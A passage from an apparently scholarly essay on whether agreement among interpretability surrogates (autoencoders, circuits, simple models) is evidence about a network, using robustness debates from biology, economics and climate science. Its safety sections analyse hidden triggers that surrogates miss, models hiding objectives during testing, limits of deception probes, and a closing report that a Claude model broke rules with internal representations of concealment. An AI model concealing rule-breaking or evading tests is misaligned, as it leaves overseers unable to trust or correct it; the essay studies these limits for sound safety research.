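The thousands of readings of one tiny network and the third of features that appear in only one run of nine suggest that invariance fails, but the copying mechanism, the shared subspaces and the thousands of features that nearly always return suggest that it survives. These findings partly bear on different claims. "The circuit uses this connection" is often false of some faithful circuit, while "the model copies by matching an earlier sequence" may be true of all of them.

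Surrogates are more likely to share a coarser claim, but a vague enough claim is true of all of them. Every autoencoder of a layer places the layer's activations somewhere in the activation space, and every circuit for a copying task implies that the model copies. A coarser claim is informative only if it could have been false. The claim about which attention heads do the copying meets this condition, because the model might have used others. The claim about the subspace in GPT-2 is harder to judge, because that subspace takes up so much of the activation space.

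The right level of detail also depends on the analyst's goal. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour by cutting one connection needs a claim about that connection, and the evidence from GPT-2 suggests that cutting a single connection will often achieve nothing. Someone who only wants to know whether the model copies text or recalls it from memory can rely on the coarser claim.

### Features found in only one run

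Paulo and Belrose found that many features missing from other runs were easy to interpret, although the masking test gives some support to the view that such features are unimportant. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something entirely different.

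The random networks showed that a feature can have a good description even if the network doesn't use it. But the masking test doesn't prove that the unstable features are unused. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, so even if removing one raised the prediction loss by a full unit on each of those tokens, a severe effect, the average loss over all tokens would rise by only 0.0018. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features in random groups, so a few important ones could easily have gone unnoticed among many that did nothing.

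If some faithful autoencoders lack the citation feature, the consensus rule doesn't let the analyst conclude either that the network has the feature or that it doesn't use it. The better test is to change the network's activations along the feature's direction, on texts that contain such citations, and see whether its predictions change.

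## Whether agreement among imperfect models is evidence

Readable surrogates are nearly always wrong about the network somewhere. Models in biology, economics and climate science are also imperfect, and scientists often trust a conclusion more when several such models support it. Philosophers of science call this practice robustness analysis, and they have argued for decades over whether such agreement is a reason to believe the conclusion. Their arguments bear directly on the consensus rule, but analysts can run the network and intervene on it, which nobody can do with next century's climate. Another difference is that analysts chose their surrogates for matching the network, so some of the agreement was inevitable.

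### The intersection of independent lies

The debate starts with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous differential equations, which nobody could solve and whose parameters nobody could measure. Biologists therefore simplify, and then can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. Heviewed similar results across these models as evidence of truth, which he called "the intersection of independent lies."

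One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. Three models support this claim. The first has two distinct habitats and assumes that, as conditions depart from their ideal, all types of organism lose fitness at the same rate. The second has a continuous range of environments and fixes the total fitness that a population can spread across them. Both ignore genetics, so Levins added a third model with one gene in two variants.

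Levins also gives an example where agreement misleads. The claim is that species with a high rate of increase have smaller average populations. It follows from the logistic equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K},$$

where $x$ is the population, $r$ its rate of increase and $K$ the number that the environment can support. Another biologist, Leigh, had derived the same claim from a model with many predators and prey and no $K$ at all. Levins still rejected it. In both models, a high $r$ makes the population grow faster when it is small but also crash faster when it is too large, and nobody had meant $r$ to describe crashes. Adding a predation term, $-px$, to the logistic equation can reverse the result. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$.

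### Independent failures and hidden dependence

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to measurements and experiments. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, call this triangulation and argue that if separate methods give the same answer, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that answer to correspond to nothing real. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, repeats Wimsatt's calculation. If each of $n$ methods misleads with probability $p_0$, independently of the others, then all of them mislead with probability $p_0^n$. For five methods that each mislead 20% of the time, that is about 0.03%.

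A reader who already knows that the methods agree needs a slightly different number. For a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that $n$ agreeing methods are wrong is

$$\frac{p_0^n}{p_0^n + (1-p_0)^n}.$$

The chance that the agreed answer is wrong is about 0.1% for the five methods above. But if each method is wrong half the time, that chance stays at one half however many agree, so the methods also have to be better than guessing.

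Independence matters even more. Suppose each model is still wrong 20% of the time, including the 10% of the time when a shared fault makes all of them wrong together.

| Models that agree | Chance they are wrong, independent failures | Chance they are wrong, possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 27% |

In the last column, two agreeing models are more trustworthy than one, but ten are less trustworthy than one. Ten models with separate weaknesses would seldom all be right, so when all ten agree, the shared fault becomes a more likely explanation.

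Pirtle et al. (2010) found that climate modellers often cite agreement among models as a source of confidence, although their field had no systematic way to assess whether the models were independent. For surrogate models, the analyst can measure this by running the original network and calculating how the surrogates' errors correlate.

How strongly agreement between surrogates supports their accuracy depends on how their errors are correlated. For the network $x_1 + x_2$ with correlated inputs, the surrogates with coefficients (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3) have errors of $0.3(x_1 - x_2)$ and $-0.3(x_1 - x_2)$, a correlation of −1. They give the same output only when $x_1 = x_2$, where both are exactly right, so their agreement is an excellent sign of accuracy. For the network $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$ with uncorrelated inputs, the surrogates with coefficients (1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.1) both leave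 out the interaction. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, so their agreement is nearly worthless as evidence. At the input (2, 2), for example, both output 4.2, while the network outputs 6. These correlations describe only the inputs that the analyst tried, and surrogates may share a fault elsewhere.

### Orzack and Sober's three cases

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, asked what agreement could prove. Suppose every model in a set implies a result $R$. There are three cases:

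- Scientists know that one of the models is true. Then $R$ is true.
- They know that all the models are false. Then $R$ may be false too, because false models can share a false implication.
- They don't know whether any of the models is true. Then they don't know whether $R$ is true either.

They also doubted that the models were independent. As Schupbach recounts their argument, Levins's method requires the models to share a biological assumption, so they can't be independent. The models also can't be logically independent if one assumes random mating and another assumes that like mates with like, because each assumption rules out the other.

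For surrogates, the first case requires a family that contains an exact copy of the network, and readable families rarely do. The second case is the usual one. A measured mismatch above zero means that the surrogate is false in some respect, and if this is true of every surrogate in the family, their agreement proves nothing by itself. The third case arises when a surrogate has passed every test so far. In the earlier network with two sufficient pathways, the A-only and B-only circuits both match every ordinary run, and both imply that only one component produces the output. An analyst who hasn't intervened on the network can't tell that both are wrong.

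Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected that calling a model simply true or false misses the point, because models are usually partly true. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share, and let $V_1, V_2, \dots$ be the parts that vary. If $C$ and $V_1$ together imply $R$, and so do $C$ and $V_2$, and so on, then

$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee \dots) \Rightarrow R.$$

If the varied parts cover every admissible alternative, the core $C$ alone implies $R$. If they cover only some, a wider range makes a stronger case that it does. Scientists use observations to choose the core and to test its predictions.

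This seems a good answer, but it concedes that agreement shows only what follows from the core, and that evidence for the core has to come from somewhere else. Lehtinen (2016) accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument holds for direct evidence for $R$, but adds that real models usually have many other results. Observations that support some of those results can support $R$ indirectly.

For surrogates, the natural core is the requirement that each one match the network to within the tolerance, and the varied part is the surrogate's form, such as its weights or splits. This core is better supported than a biologist's because the analyst has measured it. Checking a whole Rashomon set covers every form in the family, so it proves that the claim holds for any model that is in the family and meets the tolerance. To drop the family condition, the analyst would need a family broad enough to include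 the network's own behaviour. But a family that broad usually also includes surrogates altered on a small patch of inputs, so analysts who come close to Levins's ideal of covering every alternative may be left with very few claims about single cases.

### Robust theorems

Weisberg, another philosopher of science, turned Levins's idea into a procedure. Kuorikoski and colleagues list its four steps:

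1. Find out whether a set of models implies a common result.
2. Look for a structure that the models have in common.
3. State a "robust theorem" that connects the structure to the result.
4. Check whether the connection holds when the parameters change.

The standard example concerns predators and prey. In the simplest model, with $x$ prey and $y$ predators,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - axy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bxy - my.$$

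Prey multiply at rate $r$ and predators die at rate $m$, while $a$ and $b$ describe how encounters harm prey and feed predators. The two populations cycle around averages of $m/b$ prey and $r/a$ predators. A poison that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so on average there are more prey and fewer predators. With $r = 1$, $m = 0.4$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.02$, the averages are 20 prey and 10 predators. If the poison lowers $r$ to 0.8 and raises $m$ to 0.6, they become 30 and 8.

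This model leaves out nearly everything about real animals, including their ability to hide. But Weisberg and Reisman got the same result from a variety of other models, which all share negative coupling, meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. The robust theorem, called the Volterra Principle, states that a general poison has this effect in any two-species system with such coupling, other things being equal.

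The theorem is conditional, so it doesn't establish that any particular lake has negatively coupled species. Weisberg doesn't claim that robustness alone confirms the theorem. Scientists also need what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent such systems at all.

The consensus rule stops after the first step. The second step, finding the structure that the surrogates have in common, can show why they agree, and often whether the reason has anything to do with the network. Weighted sums all show no interaction between inputs, but the structure they share is addition, which the analyst put there. The Pythia circuits for copying text are a more promising case, because their shared structure includes the attention heads that do the copying. The theorem would be that a model with such heads, connected in this way, continues a repeated sequence.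 The fourth step would be to vary the words. Circuits found using common words did noticeably worse on rare ones, so it would be safer to restrict the theorem to the words researchers have tested.

### Which assumptions to vary

Kuorikoski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of assumption in economic models. Substantial assumptions describe the causes that the economist wants to make claims about. Galilean assumptions set aside other causes that probably matter, as when a model leaves out foreign trade. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics solvable. For example, an economist might assume a straight-line relationship when the theory only requires that one quantity rise with another.

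Economists should worry when a result depends on a tractability assumption, because such assumptions often have no empirical support. If the result still holds when they change, it probably comes from the substantial assumptions. The models can therefore share their substantial assumptions and don't need to be independent in every respect. Checking a result this way guards against one kind of error and shows which parts of a model the result depends on, but Kuorikoski and colleagues say it isn't empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense.

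Odenbaugh and Alexandrova replied in 2011 that robust theorems can't specify causal mechanisms, and that models are rarely independent in the way robustness analysis requires. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni agreed in *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer* (2012) that all the causal knowledge in a model comes from its substantial assumptions, but argued that drawing new conclusions from those assumptions is still worthwhile. The second objection still has some force because, as they had said themselves, economists often have to replace one unrealistic tractability assumption with another, and both can distort a result in the same direction.

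Surrogates make many tractability assumptions, such as a limit on a tree's depth or a rule that each split tests one input, although these serve to keep the surrogate readable. Analysts can relax them one at a time. For the network that approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt, every good three-level tree had a handful of income cut-offs. If splits may also test the difference between income and debt, one split reproduces the network exactly and the cut-offs disappear. Leaving out inputs, as researchers did with most of the 137 that COMPAS uses, is more like a Galilean assumption.

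The objection about mechanisms is more serious for surrogates than for economic models. An economist starts with some knowledge of causes, but a tree fitted to a network's outputs contains no assumption about what happens inside the network. If twenty trees all split on income first, their agreement still doesn't show how the network works inside. The objection is weaker for circuits, because researchers can intervene on the components and see what changes.

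### What agreement among climate models supports

The best-known dispute about agreement among models is in climate science. Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, points to 14 global climate models that differ in many ways but all include rising greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming. Lloyd concludes that greenhouse gases cause warming in the real world. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, finds no good argument that agreement among current models about the future climate makes a prediction likely to be true, should make people significantly more confident in it, or makes their evidence for it more secure. The main reason is that the models may share errors.

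These positions conflict less than they seem to. Lloyd relies on observations as well as agreement. The models reproduce twentieth-century warming, and scientists have separate evidence for many of the models' assumptions. Parker asks what agreement adds when nobody can yet check the predictions. Dethier describes Parker's view as the apparent consensus about predictions of the future, but attributes the problem to relying on agreement rather than to the models, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative.

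A prediction that a group of models agrees on could be likely to be true if the group has a good record with such predictions. Climate scientists can't collect that record for predictions about the end of the century, but analysts could collect one for surrogates. They could test 200 shared claims that can be checked directly against the network, such as "a higher income would raise this applicant's score". If 196 are true, that is some reason to trust similar claims that are harder to check. The record would be little evidence about other kinds of claim, or about applicants unlike those in the test.

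Lloyd's approach would require separate evidence for a surrogate's parts. If a circuit includes an attention head that supposedly detects earlier matches, researchers can test that head on its own. A circuit whose parts have passed such tests has more support than its overall score alone provides, and agreement among such circuits is stronger evidence.

### Ruling out rival explanations of the agreement

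Schupbach argues that we should judge a second model by whether it tests a specific doubt about the first, not by whether the two are independent. For example, two predator-prey models may be identical except that prey can hide in one of them. They share most of their possible faults, so they are far from independent. But if someone suspects that a result holds only because the prey can't hide, the model in which they can hide is the one to try.

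Brownian motion is an example from outside modelling. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and suspected that the unusual shape of that plant's pollen was the cause. Pollen from other plants moved too, so a vital force in living matter still seemed possible, but powdered minerals also moved. Decades later, the physicist Jean Perrin used a long series of such experiments to argue that the motion came from movements within the liquid. Many of the experiments were nearly identical, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

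On Schupbach's account, a new detection of a result is valuable if the preferred explanation strongly predicts it and a surviving rival strongly predicts its absence. Suppose the preferred explanation has probability $h$ and the rival has probability $h'$. If the new detection rules out the rival, and every remaining explanation predicts it about as well as the preferred one does, the preferred explanation's probability rises to

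$$\frac{h}{1 - h'}.$$

If $h$ is 0.3, eliminating a rival with a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.6, while eliminating one with a probability of 0.1 raises it only to 0.33. The best new model to try is therefore the one that could eliminate the most plausible rival, even if it resembles the old models in every other way.

This gives analysts practical advice about which surrogates to fit next. When surrogates agree, there are several possible reasons that have nothing to do with what the network learned:

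| Rival explanation of the agreement | What to change | What happens if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogates started from the same random seed | Use new seeds | The agreement disappears |
| The family can't represent the alternative | Add a family that can | A faithful surrogate disagrees |
| The attribution method makes models look alike | Use a second method | The agreement disappears |
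| The input text alone produces the feature | Randomise the network's weights | The agreement remains |

Training a few autoencoders with new seeds might settle whether the first rival explanation is correct, but training a hundred more with the same seed would not help. New seeds would not test the other three explanations.

### Whether the account extends to models

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the eliminative account for cases like Perrin's but argues that it fails for many groups of models. Movements in a liquid can explain why pollen jiggles, but the fact that an intervention will eradicate a disease doesn't explain why several epidemic models predict that it will. The explanation also requires that the models be adequate for the question, and not just by luck.

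That gap is much smaller for surrogates, because people fit them to the network's own outputs. If a network relies heavily on income, its outputs vary with income, and a tree fitted to those outputs will probably split on it. The network's behaviour is therefore one cause of what the surrogates share. In this respect surrogates resemble measuring instruments more than epidemic models, so Schupbach's account fits them better.

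Harris's other argument concerns models with incompatible assumptions, such as two climate models that represent clouds differently. It uses two imaginary rooms of people whom a detective questions about a murder:

- In Room A, at most one person saw the murder. If several people name the same suspect, the explanation can't be that they all saw it.
- In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer. Questioning a second person can't reveal anything new.

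If the difference between two models matters, at most one of them can be right for the right reason, as with the people in Room A. If it doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, as with the people in Room B. Harris concludes that Schupbach's account fails in both cases, and also for someone who doesn't know which applies.

The last step is doubtful, because the scientist's uncertainty makes the comparison informative. A scientist who is unsure can give some probability to the hypothesis that the difference between the models is irrelevant and both are adequate, and some to the rival hypothesis that the first model's result depends on how it represents clouds. If the second model then gives the same result, this eliminates the rival hypothesis, as Schupbach requires.

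Harris also points out that agreement in Room A can be good evidence without any shared explanation. If the detective knows that there is one witness and that the people haven't colluded, each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness names that suspect too. Surrogates from very different families could support a claim in the same way, provided that at least one of the families can describe the network well. That condition needs a separate argument, since fitting more surrogates won't establish it.

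### Agreement that the selection guarantees

Faithful surrogates are in Room B with respect to the network's outputs. If two surrogates each have a mismatch of at most $\varepsilon$, the mean squared difference between their outputs is at most $4\varepsilon$, because the root-mean-square distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from the network. With a tolerance of 0.018, the limit is 0.072, which is less than 2% of the variance in the output of $x_1 + x_2$. The surrogates (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3) reach this limit exactly, so no two faithful surrogates of that network differ more in their outputs.

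An analyst could have worked out before fitting any surrogates that a hundred faithful ones would all predict low scores for a large group of applicants, so their agreement doesn't count as a hundred separate findings.

Fidelity alone doesn't guarantee agreement about structure. The faithful weighted sums here all agree that both weights are positive, but this follows mathematically from the tolerance and the family, so it is only as well supported as they are. Fitting more surrogates can help show whether a claim is an invariant, but adds nothing once that is settled.

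Queries, by contrast, can provide new evidence. For the earlier network with an interaction, $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, every faithful weighted sum implied that raising $x_1$ raises the output. Two queries at $x_2 = -3$ refute this, because raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from −3 to −3.5.

Levins wanted scientists to test the predictions of a shared core, and a network's owner can often do so in seconds. Surrogates can help choose the tests. Where they disagree, querying the network can eliminate some of them, as (1, −1) did for the two lopsided surrogates. Where they all agree, the most informative queries are on inputs far from those used to select the surrogates, because selection guarantees very little about their accuracy there.

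## Whether consensus claims can support conclusions about safety

Agreement among equally faithful surrogates can give good support to a claim that a network uses some information, but much less to a claim that it lacks a behaviour or will behave well in future. The inputs on which a network could do serious harm may be rare or new, so an average measure of faithfulness can easily miss them. For example, unanimous surrogates of a bank's lending network could give a regulator good evidence that it uses applicants' postcodes, but much weaker evidence that no hidden phrase makes it approve loans it would otherwise refuse, or that it will treat next year's applicants sensibly.

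### Whether the network uses some information

If every faithful surrogate uses postcode, no model in the family can match the network closely without it, so the network's outputs probably depend on postcode or on something closely related to it. The analyst can check this by changing only the postcode, so a mistaken consensus claim of this kind is usually easy to catch.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against treating a probe's success in recovering a concept from a network's activations as proof that the network uses that concept. Ten probes might all recover applicants' sex from a lending network's activations even though no later part of the network uses that information. Their agreement would show only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter it in the activations and see whether the output changes.

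### A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 inputs

Rare behaviour is much harder to detect through consensus. Take the running example, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs, and add a trigger:

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 10t.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger occurs once in 10,000 inputs, independently of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output's variance is about 3.81, so the trigger shifts the output by about five standard deviations. In a lending network, a shift that large could get a hopeless application approved.

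As Burger points out, each region counts towards the overall mismatch only in proportion to how often inputs fall in it. The surrogate $x_1 + x_2$ is exactly right without the trigger and wrong by 10 with it, so its mismatch is

$$0.9999 \times 0 + 0.0001 \times 10^2 = 0.01.$$

Its R² is $1 - 0.01/3.81$, or about 0.9974. It scores higher than the lopsided surrogates in the original example, even though it misses the only dangerous thing the network does.

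A more flexible family doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the surrogates have the form $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + ct$, so that they can express the trigger. With the correct weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$, the mismatch is $0.0001(c-10)^2$. Requiring an R² of at least 0.99 allows a mismatch of up to 0.0381, so $c$ can range from −9.5 to 29.5. The trigger raises the output in some faithful surrogates, lowers it in others, and does nothing in others, so the consensus rule can't establish that the trigger has any effect.

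Ignoring a trigger that occurs with frequency $p$ and shifts the output by $s$ adds $ps^2$ to a surrogate's mean squared error. At an R² of 0.99, a trigger that shifts the output by 10 would have to occur more than about once in 2,600 inputs for every faithful surrogate to show that it raises the output.

Choosing the best-fitting surrogate would do better here because, with enough triggered inputs in the sample, it has the correct value, $c = 10$. The consensus rule discards that information because it treats all surrogates within the tolerance alike.

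### Making the trigger count

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a faithfulness measure into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the assessments. The trigger has little influence because few comparisons include it and averaging dilutes the large errors on those that do. An analyst can include more triggered inputs or replace the average with the largest error. Tightening the tolerance alone can also work.

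| Requirement | Range of $c$ in faithful surrogates |
|---|---|
| R² of at least 0.99 on ordinary inputs | −9.5 to 29.5 |
| R² of at least 0.998 on ordinary inputs | 1.3 to 18.7 |
| R² of at least 0.99, with the trigger in 1% of inputs | 7.8 to 12.2 |
| Largest error of 0.2, with or without the trigger | 9.8 to 10.2 |

The last row covers all inputs with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. Each of the last three requirements makes "the trigger raises the output" an invariant, but some are more practical than others.

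Tightening the tolerance works only if readable surrogates can meet it. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, the tolerance would have to require an R² above 0.99997. In the earlier example, an interaction with a coefficient of only 0.1 kept the R² of every weighted sum at or below about 0.995, so a tolerance that strict would leave no surrogates.

Oversampling inputs that contain the trigger is much more effective, but the analyst has to suspect the trigger first. When 1% of the inputs contain it, a surrogate that ignores it has an R² of only 0.79.

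A limit on the largest error applies however rare the trigger is, but the analyst still has to find where the largest error occurs. Testing random ordinary inputs is a poor way to find it, because the analyst would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of including this trigger at least once. If the trigger were a particular string of eight random letters, there would be about 209 billion strings to try.

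### Whether the network lacks some behaviour

Suppose the regulator examines a network with no trigger effect, so the true value of $c$ is zero. "The trigger has no effect" still isn't an invariant, because a surrogate with a very small $c$ is also faithful whenever the family can express the effect and the tolerance allows any more error than the best fit has. The consensus rule can only bound the effect. At an R² of 0.99, the bound is about 19.5 in either direction, which is too wide to reassure the regulator. If the family can't express a trigger effect, every surrogate in it will lack one whatever the network does, so the consensus is spurious.

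Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives, which behavioural tests can't provide. They say these tests can show that a model has some capability, or that its bias is within certain limits. But a model that hides an objective can behave the same way during testing as a model without one.

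That argument applies directly to surrogates fitted to outputs. The Rashomon set depends only on the family, the tolerance, the measure and the record of inputs and outputs. Two networks with the same record therefore have the same faithful surrogates and the same invariants. If only one of the networks has a hidden objective, no consensus claim can distinguish them.

Evidence from inside the models might support conclusions about safety. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a probe this accurate would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. The absence of an alarm would be reassuring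 only if the probe also worked on kinds of deception that its developers had not tested.

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then check claims such as "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose mention this hope as one motivation for sparse autoencoders. When they compared nine training runs, however, the features that activated least often tended to appear in only one run. An analyst who kept only the shared features would therefore tend to discard rare ones, which might include a feature for an unusual kind of lie.

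Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no deception circuit, one could still exist in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend stating what the search covered, for example that researchers found no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. The evidence can support this claim, which is narrower than "no deception circuit exists".

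### Whether it will behave well on new inputs

Li proved that a surrogate can go wrong after only a small change in the mix of inputs. In the trigger example, changing only about 1% of the inputs raises the blind surrogate's mismatch from 0.01 to about 1, if the changed inputs all contain the trigger. Every surrogate that ignores the trigger would fail at the same time.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found an early example in real networks. They trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, using sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the mechanism that determines which earlier bracket the model uses, keeping only the directions in which its activations varied most. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same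 predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

This simplification made the original model look worse at handling new inputs than it was, but another made it look better. Friedman and colleagues restricted the model to attending to exactly one earlier bracket. The simplified model closely matched the original except on more deeply nested sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. Overestimating the original is the more dangerous error for a safety decision, because someone who relied on the simplified model would expect the original to succeed in cases where it fails.

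Larger models trained to complete Java code showed similar gaps. One attention head seemed to help the model copy earlier words. Simplifying that head left 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages absent from its training data. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. One possible explanation is that features needed for new inputs account for little of the variation in familiar ones. If so, many surrogates fitted to the same familiar data could all leave out those features, and their agreement would not reveal the omission.

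#### Newer evidence from features and circuits

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied this problem in sparse autoencoders and in transcoders, which imitate the computation in one layer. A model's activations mostly occupy different directions for different kinds of text, so feature directions learned from one kind may fit another badly. They tested the surrogates on newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to elicit false statements.

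Their remedy realigns the feature directions using about 2,000 activations from the new text. In one test, GPT-2 was about to predict the word "American", and they measured how far three features favoured nationality words over other words. The score was −0.55 with the old directions and +1.39 with the realigned ones, although the features were exactly as active in both cases. An analyst using the old directions would have concluded that these features pushed GPT-2 away from nationality words.

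Giving unusual examples more weight in the original training, which resembles oversampling, helped much less reliably than realignment. On the prompts designed to elicit false statements, replacing GPT-2's activations with a transcoder's reconstruction changed the prediction loss by 0.047. Extra weight on unusual examples increased this change slightly, to 0.052, while realignment reduced it to 0.001. But realignment needs examples of the new text, which nobody has for an unforeseen situation.

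Circuits can also fail on slightly different versions of the same task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. A circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

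They also found that a faithful circuit can combine separate mechanisms. A circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on recalling items from lists. A single circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall. Someone who saw only the second circuit's scores could easily think that the model handled both tasks in the same way, and expect too much of the circuit on other tasks.

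An explanation of a single incident gives even less reason for confidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a circuit can match a model's output on one example while computing a very different function. Adding connections may worsen the match on that example while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall.

Knowledge of circuits can still help to predict behaviour, particularly failure. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) locates the circuit that a model uses for sums written in numerals and checks whether the model also uses it for sums written in words. Models almost always failed on the sums in words when they did not use this circuit, and were more likely to succeed, though not certain to, when they did. A safety team could therefore treat a missing circuit as a strong warning,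 but finding the circuit would not be enough to justify deploying the model.

### Exactly equivalent surrogates and formal guarantees

A surrogate that matches the network on every possible input avoids these problems for claims about outputs. If the surrogate never approves an applicant with no income, neither does the network, even if nobody has tested such an applicant. An analyst who has one exact surrogate doesn't need a consensus for these claims.

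A proven limit on a surrogate's largest error can support a conclusion about safety. If the network $f$ and the surrogate $g$ satisfy $|f(x) - g(x)| \le \delta$ for every input, and $g$ never exceeds $B$, then $f$ never exceeds $B + \delta$. For example, if the surrogate never gives applicants without income a score above 3, and $\delta$ is 0.5, the network never scores them above 3.5. A limit on the average error can't support this conclusion.

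Solvers can prove such a limit by searching for the input with the largest error. Many networks are built from neurons that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Once a solver fixes which neurons are at zero, the network is linear and easy to check. The solver therefore tries both cases for one neuron at a time, and discards any case in which it can prove that the error stays below $\delta$. If it discards every case, the limit holds for all inputs. If the limit is false, a complete search eventually finds an input that breaks it.

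The number of combinations can double with each neuron, so 300 neurons allow up to about $10^{90}$. Solvers usually avoid checking most of them, and Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for one common type of problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. In the worst case, though, that speedup lets a solver handle only 10 to 20 more neurons in the same time. Approximate surrogates also take a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that one kind, which spans a model's layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a model with nine billion parameters.

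Someone also has to state the safety property precisely. "Never approve an applicant with no income" is easy to write as a condition on inputs and outputs, but "never deceive the user" is harder because whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true and what the user will infer.

Even an exact match between a surrogate's outputs and the original model's doesn't determine the original's internal mechanism, so it can't rule out a hidden objective. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that two scientific models can predict a phenomenon perfectly when only one has the right structure, and that faithful explanations of the models don't show which one.

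### The best case for consensus claims

Consensus claims are still useful for rejecting unsupported conclusions. Suppose a company presents the surrogate $x_1 + x_2$, with an R² of 0.997, as evidence that a certain phrase has no effect on its network. If the regulator accepts any R² above 0.99, surrogates with $c = -9$ and $c = 29$ also qualify, so the company's evidence can't support its claim. The same check exposes a surrogate picked because it looks fair.

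Here, too, the surrogates' disagreement shows which test to run. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with the trigger present, the faithful surrogates predict anything from −9.5 to 29.5. A single query resolves the disagreement, since the network outputs 10. Random testing would probably need thousands of queries to include the trigger even once. But using the surrogates this way works only if someone has thought to include the trigger phrase as one of their inputs.

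One research problem illustrates why modest claims can be worthwhile. Barez and colleagues describe three successive explanations, each based on careful work, of small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes combining rotations. Researchers published the first in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Someone who had asserted only what the first two shared would probably have had less to retract.

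A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and a consensus claim would be one of several pieces of evidence in it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes interpretability and formal proofs as possible evidence. Its criteria for judging evidence include independence, coverage and reproducibility. A consensus claim can be strong on reproducibility, since anyone with the same data and surrogate family can repeat the check. It is weaker on independence, and its coverage is limited by the inputs.

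### Interpretability evidence in release decisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses interpretability in some of its safety testing before release. *Section 4a* summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model and its tests. It describes 24 hours of alignment testing before Anthropic made the model available in its internal agentic tools, with interpretability staff on the review team. According to the summary, when the model broke rules, its activations regularly contained representations of rule-breaking and concealment, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them.

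*White-Box Interpretability* describes one of the methods, a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, researchers also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed. Such an intervention provides better evidence than a feature's label.

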